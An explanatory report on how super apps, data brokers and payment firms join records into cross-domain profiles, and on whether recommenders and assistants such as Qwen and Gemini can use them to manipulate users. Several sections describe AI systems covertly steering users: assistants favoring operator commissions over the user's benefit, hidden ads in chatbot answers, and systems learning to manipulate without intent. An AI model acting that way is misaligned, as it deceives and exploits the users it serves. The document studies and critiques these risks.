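# Cross-domain behavioral profiles and the power of recommender and assistant systems to manipulate users

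## What a cross-domain profile is, and what counts as manipulation

A cross-domain profile is a record of one person built from several areas of their life. A super app, such as WeChat in China or Grab in Southeast Asia, offers many services in a single app, usually including payments and messaging. It can log a taxi ride, a dinner order, an electricity bill and a chat under one account. Advertising and payment firms build similar profiles by matching records that separate companies collected.

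Two kinds of software use such profiles. A recommender system chooses which items, posts, offers or ads a person sees. An assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice and may act for its user. The common fear is that a system with the whole profile could manipulate the person it describes. That fear rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The combined record has to predict the person's behavior better than one service's records do, acting on those predictions has to change what the person does, and the way it does so has to count as manipulation.

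### How companies join the records

Data from different domains is easiest to join when one company runs all the services involved. Grab, which offers rides, food delivery, parcels, payments and loans in eight countries, tracks each customer's activity across all its services under a single user ID, so records of taxi trips and food orders are already linked.

To link their records about a person, separate companies need identifying information that they both hold. *Cross-Device Tracking* (2017), a staff report of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes two methods. Deterministic matching uses something that identifies the person, such as a login or an email address. Probabilistic matching infers identity from indirect evidence. For example, if a phone shares an internet address with an office computer during the day and with a home computer at night, all three probably belong to one person.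 Location data makes the inference more certain.

Companies can match their customers without showing each other email addresses. They hash each address, which means using a formula to turn it into a random-looking string. The same address always gives the same string, so if a shop, a news site and a video service each send the string to an advertising network, the network can tell that they share a customer. *Pervasive identity surveillance for marketing purposes* (Christl and Toner, 2024) describes a much larger version of this at LiveRamp, a US data broker. LiveRamp ties names, postal addresses, phone numbers, emails and device identifiers to one code per person, and has these records for about 700 million people. A client that sends in its customer list gets back codes it can use to link its records with those of other firms. The industry presents the code as a privacy measure, but Christl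 and Toner argue that it joins databases better than a name would. They worked mostly from LiveRamp's software documentation, so their evidence is stronger on what clients can do with the codes than on what clients actually do.

Payments supply another key for linking records. When a phone wallet replaces a card number with a token, merchants would normally lose the link between those purchases and ones made with the card itself. Mastercard's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry* documents a 29-character value that stays attached to the account and links both kinds of transaction, so that merchants can keep running fraud checks and loyalty schemes. PayPal (2026) went further in April with an advertising identifier built on verified PayPal and Venmo accounts, which it offers to other advertising firms. In a January announcement, PayPal (2026) tells advertisers that it sees the whole journey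 of a runner who searches for marathon shoes, compares prices, asks an AI assistant, reads reviews, pays a friend on Venmo for a race entry and buys the gear through PayPal. This is a sales pitch, and only the last two steps clearly run through PayPal's own services.

A company can join its data with another company's without letting anyone outside read an individual's record. Uber (2025) lets advertisers match their customer lists with its trip and meal data inside a "clean room", a protected system run by LiveRamp that releases only aggregated results. Advertisers can also use it to build joint audiences and target them on Uber, so a person can receive an ad because of a joined record that the advertiser never saw.

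### From records to a user embedding

Joined records are of little use to a recommender until they are condensed, usually into a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a person's recorded behavior so that other models can use it. Grab's teams used to build such summaries by hand from hundreds or thousands of separate measures, such as rides per week or average spending. Their newer model learns the summary from the data.

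Grab's model represents every fact about a customer as a pair of a label, such as "viewed a merchant", and a value, such as that merchant's number. Separate encoders turn text, numbers, identifiers and map coordinates into vectors of the same kind so the model can relate a search for chicken rice to a spot on the map. In training, the model learns to fill in hidden pairs and to predict the customer's next action, both its type (booking a ride, searching for groceries) and its content (which destination, which words). It produces two embeddings, one for long-term habits and one for recent activity. Grab recomputes embeddings daily for millions of active users and feeds them to models that choose ads, detect fraud and estimate which customers are about to leave.

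Grab illustrates the benefit of joining data across services with a customer who takes a ride to a shopping mall and, two hours later, searches for Japanese food from the same place. Models that handle rides and food separately treat these as unrelated events, while a joint model can use the drop-off point as context for the search. The example is plausible, but Grab publishes no ablation (a test that removes one data source to see how much performance falls) to support it, and it describes merging all its data streams into one training set as future work. Other super apps build similar summaries. *Query as Anchor* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Alipay's parent company Ant Group, condenses 90 days of bills, searches, app lists and three other sources into one embedding.

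### Predicting a person and changing what they do

This kind of training rewards correct predictions of what a customer will do next. It doesn't measure what the same customer would have done under a different offer, which is what anyone trying to influence people needs to know.

Suppose a shop can send one discount. Customer A buys with probability 0.90 without it and 0.91 with it. Customer B buys with probability 0.10 without it and 0.25 with it. A model that predicts purchases would select A, who is indeed more likely to buy. But the discount raises A's chance of buying by only 0.01, and B's by 0.15. This change in the probability of a person's action, caused by a message or offer, is called uplift. A system built to steer people would select B, whose uplift is larger. With a hundred customers of each kind, the discount brings one extra sale from the As and fifteen from the Bs. It also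 goes to ninety As who would have paid full price.

Greater accuracy does not fix this. The standard score for such models is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A purchase model with a perfect AUC would still rank buyers like A at the top.

Uplift is also harder to learn, because nobody can observe the same customer at the same moment both with and without the offer. A company has to randomize its offers or find data in which chance decided who saw what. Much of the evidence in advertising comes from neither method. PayPal reports that spending at the retailer Ulta Beauty through PayPal rose 20% during a campaign compared with the weeks before it. The campaign targeted a "high-intent" audience, meaning people like customer A, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate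 the effect of the ads from that of a seasonal sale or from purchases those shoppers would have made anyway.

Steering means changing what a person would otherwise do or believe. People don't mind many kinds of steering, such as a reminder to take a pill.

### What an extra data source is worth

Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026), in *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, carry the same distinction over to data. They measure a source by the improvement in decisions that it allows. Let $X$ be what a platform knows about a user, $\pi$ a rule that turns this knowledge into a choice of ad, $\omega$ the user's true and partly hidden type, and $r$ the reward, for instance a click. The value of knowing $X$ is the average reward under the best possible rule:

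$$V_X = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\pi(X), \omega)\,]$$

A source's value is the amount by which it raises $V$, so a source that improves every forecast but never changes which ad appears has no value.

Two data sources are complements if each is worth more when the other is present, and substitutes if each is worth less. Mosaffa and Rafieian use a test for this from the economic theory of Börgers and colleagues (2013). It compares V(both) − V(one), the value the other source adds to the data already in hand, with V(other) − V(neither), the value it adds when there is no other data.

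Their example is a New York Knicks fan. Knowing that the fan is in New York helps to sell a ticket to a home game, but does little to sell a shirt that ships nationwide. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the test. Of 100 users, 50 are fans, 50 are in New York, and 30 are both. A general ad earns 50 cents from any user. A ticket ad earns $1 from a fan in New York and nothing from anyone else. A shirt ad earns $1 from any fan and nothing from anyone else. The platform shows each user one ad. In one case it chooses between the general ad and the ticket ad, and in the other between the general ad and the shirt ad.

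| What the platform knows | Best total, tickets | Best total, shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50 | $50 |
| Location only | $55 | $55 |
| Interest only | $55 | $75 |
| Both | $65 | $75 |

For tickets, location data adds $10 if the platform can already identify the fans and $5 if it cannot, so the two data sources are complements. For shirts, location data adds $5 on its own, because New Yorkers are more often fans, but it adds nothing if the platform can already identify the fans, so the sources are substitutes.

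So the same two sources, in the same population, can satisfy the inequality or violate it depending on what the platform is selling. The formal definition requires the inequality to hold in every decision problem, but Mosaffa and Rafieian test it in only one, the choice among ten ads with clicks as the reward. Their result does not by itself show that the inequality holds for lending or news. $V$ measures the platform's reward, so it rises when more people click or borrow, whether or not they are better off for it.

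### Where steering becomes manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. Examples include lying and playing on guilt or a common bias. The paper contrasts this with rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion, which removes options until only one makes sense. In both of those cases, the target usually knows what is going on.

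Under this definition, whether a "nudge", a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, is manipulative depends on the case. A nutrition label is not manipulative because it hides nothing. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria works partly because diners do not notice the arrangement, so Susser and colleagues call it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

Profiles can reveal weaknesses peculiar to one person, whereas older manipulation techniques relied on biases that nearly everyone shares. Susser and colleagues give the example of a doctor's ad. A banner with contact details on a health website simply informs people, but the ad is manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and it is shown only to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

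*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a different problem, which is that a system may learn to manipulate people even though nobody at the company wanted it to. The paper breaks manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and describes difficulties with each. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so raises its reward in training. For instance, a recommender might get more reward by making its users more predictable. The system may never act on that incentive, so the paper adds intent, defined as a systematic pattern of behavior that serves an objective. This definition doesn't assume that the system has a mind, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in this sense. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this view, someone who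 knows and agrees is persuaded, and someone who knows but does not agree is coerced. But people can be unaware of the decision rule, the training or the existence of the system, and it is unclear which kind of unawareness counts. Judging harm requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and deciding which changes are bad.

The two accounts differ on intention and harm. Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence covertly. They hold that manipulation always does some harm because it damages people's ability to act for their own reasons, even when it leaves them healthier or richer. Carroll and colleagues allow for manipulation that no human intended, and leave open whether harm belongs in the definition. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous,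 so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically.

The role of covertness is also contested. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that it is sometimes misleading. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of conversational AI, counts steering as manipulation only if both the steering and the system's objective are hidden. The definition that fits most of this literature is steering that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it, often covertly. EU and Chinese law use their own criteria.

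### A loan offer at the right hour

Suppose a payment app offers a woman a short loan at eleven on a Thursday night because its model predicts she is most likely to accept then. She can see the lender's name, the interest rate and the repayment date, but not why the offer came at that hour.

The app steered her if her acceptance depended on the offer or its timing. The choice of hour alone does not show this. If she had already decided to borrow and would have taken the same loan at noon, she is customer A, and the app predicted her well without changing much.

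If it does, whether the offer counts as manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account depends on why the hour works. Perhaps she does her household accounts then, and the timing is convenient. Perhaps she is tired, has just seen her balance after paying the rent, and wants the worry to stop, in which case the offer looks a lot like the psychiatrist's ad. The app's data may not distinguish the two cases, since both are recorded as an offer, an hour and an acceptance. Intention is also hard to apply as a test, because the lender's staff may never have thought about tired customers. They asked for more accepted loans and the system found the hour. Carroll and colleagues mention a looser standard from the philosopher Marcia Baron, which would cover this lender because under it, it is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about the means.

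Their four headings of incentive, intent, covertness and harm divide the case differently. The incentive exists as soon as training rewards accepted loans. Intent can be tested by changing the hour at which customers tend to accept and checking whether the offers follow. An app that sends everyone an offer at nine regardless would not show intent under this test. The customer can see the loan offer but not the reason for its timing, which makes the timing covert. A line explaining that the offer appeared because her balance is low would make it less so, though Susser and colleagues doubt that notice alone neutralizes an influence. Harm depends on what would have happened without the loan, which might have been an overdraft fee, a loan from her sister or a night's sleep. If the loan saved her a bigger fee, she may be better off, but Susser and colleagues would still object to how she came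 to take it.

The best reason to call the offer manipulative would be evidence that she accepts at that hour because her judgment is worse. A lender could look for this evidence by, for example, letting borrowers cancel free of charge the next day and comparing cancellation rates between those who signed at random night hours and those who signed at noon.

Joined data is behind such a case only if it improves prediction, the better prediction lets the system steer people more, and the added steering is manipulative. Any of these steps can fail. Food orders may add nothing to what the payments already reveal. A better forecast may only find more customers like A. More steering may come from a clearer explanation of a good offer, which is persuasion. Manipulation can also happen without joined data or prediction. For example, a countdown clock hurries shoppers even when the seller knows nothing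 about them. A full test would randomly give a system either the joined profile or one service's records, compare both groups with people who received no offer, and then find out how the offer influenced the people whose behavior it changed. Almost no published study does all of that.

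## Assistants connected to payments, orders, maps and messages: Qwen and Gemini

Two assistants with very large user bases can now draw on several areas of a person's life. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can shop, book travel and pay. Google's Gemini can read a user's email, calendar, photos and search history with the user's permission. The launch announcements describe the assistants' features, what they can access, and who earns money when a user follows their advice. They include no measurements of how much combining the records helps the assistants predict or steer users.

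### What Qwen can reach

Alibaba opened the Qwen app to the public in November 2025. In January, Alibaba (2026) connected it to the marketplace Taobao, the fast-delivery service Taobao Instant Commerce, the payment app Alipay, the travel agency Fliggy and the map app Amap. From a single request, Qwen could order food and pay for it, or plan a trip and book the flights and hotels. At the launch event, an Alibaba vice president asked Qwen for 40 cups of bubble tea, and it placed the order, applied the discounts and paid. Invited testers could also have Qwen phone a restaurant, ask for a child seat and produce a transcript of the call.

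Qwen's list of services has grown quickly. In May, Alibaba gave it the entire catalog of Taobao and its sister site Tmall, more than 4 billion products (Alibaba, 2026). Outside companies, including KFC and the coffee chain Luckin, joined in June (Wu, *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents*, 2026). By November the app offered help in more than 20 service areas, according to a Chinese news report on Alibaba's results (程, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, 2026). Alibaba was also preparing a personal assistant that handles flight-delay claims and refunds (TechNode, *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping*, 2026).

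A connection to a service doesn't necessarily give Qwen that service's records about the user. Alipay can take a payment without telling Qwen what the user bought last month. Alibaba's announcements, together with China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026), mention the following uses of personal records:

| Service | What it does in Qwen | Personal record mentioned |
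|---|---|---|
| Taobao and Tmall | Recommends and orders goods | Order history |
| Alipay | Pays, and guides users to public services | None beyond the payment |
| Amap | Gives routes and directions | None |
| SF Express, a courier | Arranges deliveries | Saved address |
| Qieman Xiaogu, an investment agent | Suggests investments | The user's portfolio |

Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple planned to bring Qwen to Chinese iPhones in December, through Siri, writing tools and image recognition. Running the model on a phone does not by itself give it access to the user's Taobao orders.

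Alibaba's consent rules are clearest for payments. Qwen can complete a transaction in the chat only after the user explicitly confirms it, and it needs the user's authorization to help with public services such as passport renewals. But Alibaba describes the use of order history as an ordinary part of the app and mentions no separate switch for it.

Inside the Taobao app, a shopper can give the Qwen assistant a target price for an item from a chosen seller. If the price falls to that level within 30 days, the assistant places the order automatically. The shopper confirms the purchase in advance, perhaps three weeks before the order is placed, and may no longer want the item by then.

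### What Gemini can reach

Google's equivalent feature, Personal Intelligence, starts with a choice. It launched in January 2026 for paying US subscribers and is off by default, as Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps* explains. Google lets users connect every available service, pick some or decline. The services fall into four groups:

- Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive
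- Photos, including what Google infers from the pictures
- saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping
- YouTube history

Users can also switch the feature off for a single chat. Google said in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that it planned to extend the feature to more countries and to people who do not pay.

In an example from Google, Gemini helped Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, choose tires for his family's minivan. It found the right size using Gmail and Photos, then suggested all-weather options after seeing family road trips in the pictures, according to ChannelNews' *Google Gemini Just Got Smarter About You*. Gemini looked up the size, but it used the road trips to guess how the family drives, and such guesses can be wrong. Google warned at launch that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and conclude that they love golf, when they go there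 because their son plays.

Google has been slower to let Gemini make purchases. In November 2025 it introduced its own price tracker for US shoppers, which can buy an item from participating shops when the price falls to a level the shopper has chosen. Unlike with the Taobao version, the shopper must first confirm the purchase and delivery details. In February 2026 Google announced a test version of Gemini that operates food-delivery and ride apps on some Samsung and Pixel phones, in a window where the user can watch and stop it.

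### Ordering dinner near a meeting

Suppose a woman types "order dinner near my meeting" into each assistant.

Qwen first needs the meeting's address, which the user may have to supply because Alibaba's announcements list no calendar among the connected services. Amap can then locate the address, and Taobao Instant Commerce can list the restaurants that deliver there, with menus, prices and current promotions. If she usually orders noodles, her order history may move noodles up the list. Qwen then proposes a meal, much as it recommends a drink to someone who asks for a cup of coffee in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem*. After she confirms, Alipay processes the payment and a courier receives the address.

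With Personal Intelligence on, Gemini can take the time and place from Calendar. Gmail may contain the invitation and receipts from earlier dinners, and her saved Maps data may include restaurants she likes, so she has less to explain. But Google does not own a restaurant-delivery service, so Gemini has to place the order through another company's app, which also records the purchase.

In both cases the request adds to the profile. A delivery app working alone would record a meal, an address and an hour. A request to the assistant also includes the reason, in this case that the user had a meeting that evening and expected to be hungry. People tell assistants their reasons because it gets them better answers. A company that keeps these conversations can therefore learn what it would otherwise have to infer from purchases and locations.

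### Training and advertising terms

Companies can use such a conversation to answer the request, to train later models and to choose ads. Permission for one use does not imply permission for the others.

Qwen's terms on training are broad. 通义 (2025), the March 2025 user agreement for the app, then called Tongyi, lets the operator use what people type and the model's answers to develop and improve its services. The operator must first encrypt the material and remove identifying details so that nobody can link it to a person. The agreement also lets people log in with a Taobao or Alipay account. It predates the shopping and payment features and has no rule on whether conversations may influence ads.

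The privacy policy of Qwen Chat, a related web service, states more explicitly that Alibaba may use de-identified content to improve its AI models. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford center that grades AI developers on disclosure, quotes that policy but gives Alibaba no credit on this point because the company does not say which other products supply training data.

De-identification mainly protects people from a model memorizing their details. It does little to limit personalization, because the assistant is still linked to the user's account when it recommends a meal.

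Google said at launch that it does not train Gemini directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. It does train on limited information, such as prompts and Gemini's responses, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal data. This filtering matters because an answer about a dinner reservation may repeat much of the confirmation email. Google stated on its Gemini privacy pages in 2025 that it did not use Gemini conversations to show ads and would tell users if that changed.

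Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has instead used people's conversations with its AI assistant to select posts and ads in most countries since December 16, 2025. It gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or several other sensitive subjects to choose ads. Users could opt out only by not using the assistant.

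OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI chooses them partly by the subject of the conversation. The company said that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users could turn ad personalization off. It excluded ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

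Meta uses the conversation to choose ads that people see later elsewhere in its business, while OpenAI places the ad next to the conversation. The user can more easily tell what prompted OpenAI's ad, but also sees it while still deciding, when a well-timed offer can influence them more.

### How the operators earn money

A super app can charge little for its most frequently used service, payments, because they bring people back every day and the company profits from the other things it sells them. Ant Group, Alibaba's affiliate and the owner of Alipay, disclosed in its 2020 listing documents that credit brought in 39% of its revenue in the first half of that year and payments 36%. Those percentages have probably changed, since regulators stopped the listing and forced Ant to reorganize, but they show why a payment company wants to know who might borrow. In June, *Alipay introduces AI-powered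 Abao* (Wu, 2026) reported that Alipay was testing its own assistant.

Alibaba's marketplaces earn mainly from merchants, who pay commissions and buy advertising. Qwen's shopping functions are free to users. The app's paid plans, introduced in August, are for office work and cost up to 1,499 yuan a year, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans Up to RMB1,499* (2026). When a person asks Qwen for a toothbrush, toothbrush sellers are therefore paying for the service, at least indirectly. Google is in a similar position. It sells Gemini subscriptions, but its parent company gets most of its revenue from advertising.

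The operator and the user often want the same thing, though their interests differ in a few cases. For example, both are worse off if the user gets a bad dinner.

When Qwen orders a meal through Taobao Instant Commerce, it helps an Alibaba business that was still losing money in autumn 2026 and competes with the delivery company Meituan. Meituan might be the better choice for that order. An assistant can honestly compare every restaurant on Alibaba's list without mentioning a cheaper one elsewhere.

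An assistant can also influence whether someone buys at all. Alibaba says that Qwen helps shoppers discover "latent needs" during everyday conversation, and it plans alerts for when a regular purchase is running low. Such an alert may keep someone from running out of coffee. A shopping suggestion in the middle of an unrelated chat is harder to defend as help, because the person didn't ask for it and the operator earns nothing if the person needs nothing.

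Alibaba is also upgrading Dianxiaomi, a customer-service system for merchants, so that AI agents can handle complex conversations and close sales. Shoppers may soon ask one Alibaba assistant whether to trust what another Alibaba assistant has told them. Alibaba reported in August that merchants' AI tools also automate their advertising.

An assistant could depart only slightly from the woman's interests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three restaurants can deliver to the meeting. The woman would value the first meal at 30 yuan more than its price, the second at 27 and the third at 15. The operator would earn 2, 8 and 12 yuan from them, respectively. An assistant that considers only her benefit picks the first. If it adds the operator's earnings to her benefit, the totals are 32, 35 and 27, and it picks the second. She loses 3 yuan of value and the operator gains 6. If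 it gives the operator's earnings four times the weight, the totals are 38, 59 and 63, and it picks the third. She then loses 15 yuan of value and may start to doubt its recommendations.

A profile that combines data from several services would help the operator estimate how much a user values each meal. The operator could use those estimates to find her the best dinner, or the most profitable one she would accept without complaint. The second use is especially hard to detect from outside, since she gets a decent meal and confirms the payment herself. Alibaba's announcements do not explain whether or how Qwen weighs commissions. Finding out would require a test that varies commissions while keeping the meals, prices and customers the same.

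### The operators' case

The operators have a good case for joining these services, because it can save users effort and money. Booking a trip can take a dozen searches, several accounts and repeated attempts to fill in a form. An assistant that can see the user's dates, compare flights and pay removes most of this work. It can also find savings that people miss. During shopping festivals, Taobao's assistant works out which combination of coupons saves the most, a calculation that Alibaba's own promotions have made difficult.

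Connecting services may also reduce mistakes. Prices and stock change constantly, and a shopping assistant with incomplete data can recommend the wrong item, as Modern Retail (2026) points out. Alibaba controls the catalog and has an affiliate that handles payments, so it can check that an item exists before offering it, while an outside assistant relies on the data each shop provides. This is a much stronger reason to share product data than to share personal data, because Qwen needs the current price of a kettle whether or not it knows who is buying.

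The operators argue that personal data improves recommendations. Someone who buys wide shoes every year, for example, should not have to specify the width again. Alibaba says that Qwen's model also learned from more than two decades of the company's transaction data, which could help even a customer with no history. Because the assistant uses both general shopping knowledge and the customer's own orders, users can't tell from a good recommendation which of them produced it. An ablation that removed only the personal history would show how much that history contributes.

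Access is perhaps the strongest argument for connected assistants. Many older people who struggle with menus, small text and nested settings may find it easier to make a spoken request. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* presents the app as a way for elderly users and people outside big cities to shop with AI, and reports 120 million orders in six days. Those orders came during a Lunar New Year promotion, so they are weak evidence of what people would do without the incentives. Alibaba later counted 250 million people who had shopped with AI for the first time through Qwen, according to TechCentral.ie. Even if many came for a discount, an assistant that helps someone renew a passport or claim a benefit is valuable to them.

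The operators can also point out that Google asks permission before connecting its services and Qwen asks before it pays. These steps protect against unwanted access and purchases. They protect less against a biased recommendation, because a confirmation screen shows the meal and the price but not the restaurants the assistant passed over. A user can consent to every step without knowing why the assistant recommended that meal. Competition provides some protection, since people can leave an assistant if they notice that it serves them badly.

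### Ads inside chatbot answers

Experiments suggest that many people would not notice ads in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works personalized product ads into its answers, and divided 179 participants among versions with no ads, unlabeled ads and labeled ads. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and rated the answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, participants described them as manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

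That change of opinion matters because Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is hidden, and the participants objected to an influence they hadn't noticed while it was operating. But a rating measures what people think of an answer, and someone can like an answer and still ignore the product in it.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a behavioral experiment in which a conversational model significantly shifted consumers' preferences. This is evidence of steering, and because the steering went undetected, it may also count as manipulation. The experiment did not compare a joined profile with a narrower one, so it does not show that a record of someone's payments and meals would have made the steering stronger.

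Neither experiment shows how the ads that companies now sell will affect users. OpenAI's labeled box below an answer is easier to recognize as an ad than a product name inside a sentence. Qwen's recommendations are harder to classify, because a shopping assistant is supposed to name products, and a paid suggestion can look like an unpaid one. Labels may help less than regulators hope if people don't use the controls that come with them. Participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment who wanted to change their privacy settings tended to ask the chatbot to do it rather than use the disclosure notice.

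## Alipay's user model and its loan-offer trial

Unlike the launch announcements for Qwen and Gemini, papers by Alipay's owner, Ant Group, report tests of both prediction and steering. Yuan and colleagues used ten tasks to test how well their user-embedding model, Query-as-Anchor, could predict what Alipay customers do. They then used it in a live trial to choose when automated phone calls would offer customers a loan, which tested whether acting on such predictions changes customers' behavior. Other Ant Group papers report results with some of the data removed, which gives a rough idea of what each source adds.

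### How the model builds a profile

The model uses 90 days of records from six sources:

- bills, which record the customer's payments
- use of mini-programs, the small apps that run inside Alipay
- paths through Alipay's pages
- installed apps
- searches
- a table of account features

Bills alone give Alipay something close to a cross-domain profile, since a subway fare, a dinner and a game purchase each produce a bill. Alipay then adds the other five sources.

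The model first turns each event, such as a payment, into a vector, using a text encoder and a small network trained for that event's data source. It averages the vectors from each source into a summary, which smooths over one-off events, and merges the six summaries into a vector for the whole person. It then passes all three kinds of vector to a small language model. A task that depends on broad habits can use the summaries, while fraud detection can use finer detail.

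The input ends with a plain-language question, such as what the customer will probably do next. Because the language model processes its input from left to right, it can use everything before the question when processing it. The output is an embedding of 128 numbers that depends on both the customer and the question, so the same person gets different embeddings for questions about fraud and takeout.

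Engineers can also tune the model to a task by training six extra input vectors on labeled customers while keeping the rest of the model fixed. This tuning can matter more than the wording of the question. *Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares an earlier Ant Group model's results with and without handwritten instructions. An instruction raised the AUC for predicting game purchases from 0.979 to 0.981, but lowered it for food preferences from 0.853 to 0.838. Tuning raised the AUC for food preferences to 0.856.

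Putting the question last also saves money, because Ant Group processes a customer's history once, stores the intermediate results and reruns only the question for each new task. It refreshes embeddings daily for hundreds of millions of users on 100 graphics processors, and each additional task needs about one more processor. A company that has built such a profile to catch fraud can therefore use it to sell loans at little extra cost.

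### How the model learns

Each training example contains a customer's records, a question and an answer. Some of the answers list what the customer did in the following period. A language model writes the others. It picks topics that suit the customer, such as financial planning or health management, from a list of 72, then writes a question on each, answers it from the records and checks the answer against them.

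In an invented example from Yuan and colleagues, a customer's records contain subway fares of 3 to 7 yuan, parking fees and six train tickets, but no flights. The conclusion in the answer is that the customer owns a car, uses it only for short trips and prefers cheap travel. None of this is stated in any single record. Training on such answers teaches the model to infer traits from scattered records, but the answers are another model's guesses, which the training treats as correct.

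The main training method is contrastive, which means that the model learns to match each customer with the right answer and to keep them apart from other customers' answers. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of customer $i$, $a_i$ the embedding of the correct answer, $s$ a measure of how similar two embeddings are, and $\tau$ a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from poor ones. In simplified form, the penalty for customer $i$ is

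$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(u_i,\,a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(u_i,\,a_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum covers the answers of every customer in the training batch, including customer $i$. Suppose the batch has three customers and $\tau$ is 0.1. If a customer's similarity is 0.8 to the right answer and 0.5 and 0.2 to the other two, the fraction is about 0.95 and the penalty is about 0.05. If the similarity to the right answer falls to 0.5, the fraction falls to about 0.49 and the penalty rises to about 0.72.

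The full formula also pushes customers apart from one another and answers apart from one another. It skips pairs that are too similar because two commuters, for example, may well share a correct answer. At the same time, the model learns to write out the answer word by word. The contrastive part matters most, and removing it lowered the average AUC before tuning from 0.810 to 0.767.

### Ten prediction tasks

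Yuan and colleagues tested the tuned model on about 500,000 customers per task. In each task, the model predicts whether a customer will do something at least once within a set period, or whether Alipay's risk systems will flag that customer. The last column shows the best result among the eight other models in the comparison.

| Task | Query-as-Anchor AUC | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in an interest community | 0.668 | 0.652 |
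| Click on concert content | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Login | 0.844 | 0.951 |
| Use of Ant Forest, a tree-growing game | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| Fraud flag | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Money-laundering flag | 0.944 | 0.924 |
| Takeout interest | 0.881 | 0.853 |
| Brand sensitivity | 0.854 | 0.753 |
| Big-sale sensitivity | 0.635 | 0.620 |
| Cost-performance sensitivity | 0.919 | 0.854 |

The results vary widely by task. Ant Forest use is probably easy to predict because people who play it tend to play it often. Concert clicks are rarer and depend on who is touring, and predictions from 90 days of records are only slightly better than guessing.

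Yuan and colleagues' model had the highest average score across the ten tasks, at 0.823 against 0.783 for the next best model. They write that it was also best on every task, but in their own results three older models scored about 0.95 on login, where theirs scored 0.844.

The last four tasks belong to a group that the paper calls "marketing sensitivity". A customer counts as brand-sensitive after any interaction with a brand campaign, such as a click or a claimed coupon, and as cost-sensitive after any interaction with value-for-money content. These tasks therefore predict whether customers will respond to marketing, rather than how much the marketing changes their behavior (uplift).

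Tuning helped most with brand sensitivity, raising the AUC from 0.798 to 0.854. A company that runs many campaigns collects the labels for such tuning as a by-product, so its customers' past reactions help it choose whom to target next.

### What each source adds

Yuan and colleagues report that tuning for takeout increased the weight the model places on bills by 26%, but they do not report results with a data source removed. Such a test, called an ablation, would be better evidence that a source matters, because a model can give a source more weight even if its predictions would be just as accurate without it. Two earlier Ant Group papers include an ablation.

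Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable and Forecastable User Targeting Foundation Model*, describe FOUND, a system that lets a marketer type one sentence and get a list of matching customers. Alipay has used it since 2024, and the paper reports 30% more clicks among customers it selected as likely to sell a used car. FOUND combines three groups of data: behavior sequences, account tables and search text. For comparison, Dou and colleagues tested models limited to one group, and a simple model that places the three groups' embeddings side by side. These are the AUCs on the four commercial tasks:

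| Data and method | App clicks | App activity | Phone rental | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account tables only | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.825 | 0.858 |
| Search text only | 0.789 | 0.727 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Behavior only, best model | 0.868 | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| All three, side by side | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.961 |
| All three, FOUND | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.989 |

Simply placing the data side by side raised AUC by 0.4 to 1.1 points (a point is 0.01) over the best behavior-only model. FOUND added another 1.5 to 3.2 points. It combines the sources more flexibly, but it was also trained on descriptions of customers' later behavior, so the extra points are not all due to the data.

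These gains probably understate the value of combining data from different areas of life, because the comparisons measure what a little more data adds to behavior-only models that already used bills, page visits and mini-programs together. Neither paper tests what happens when a company that knows only someone's food orders gains access to their travel or payment data.

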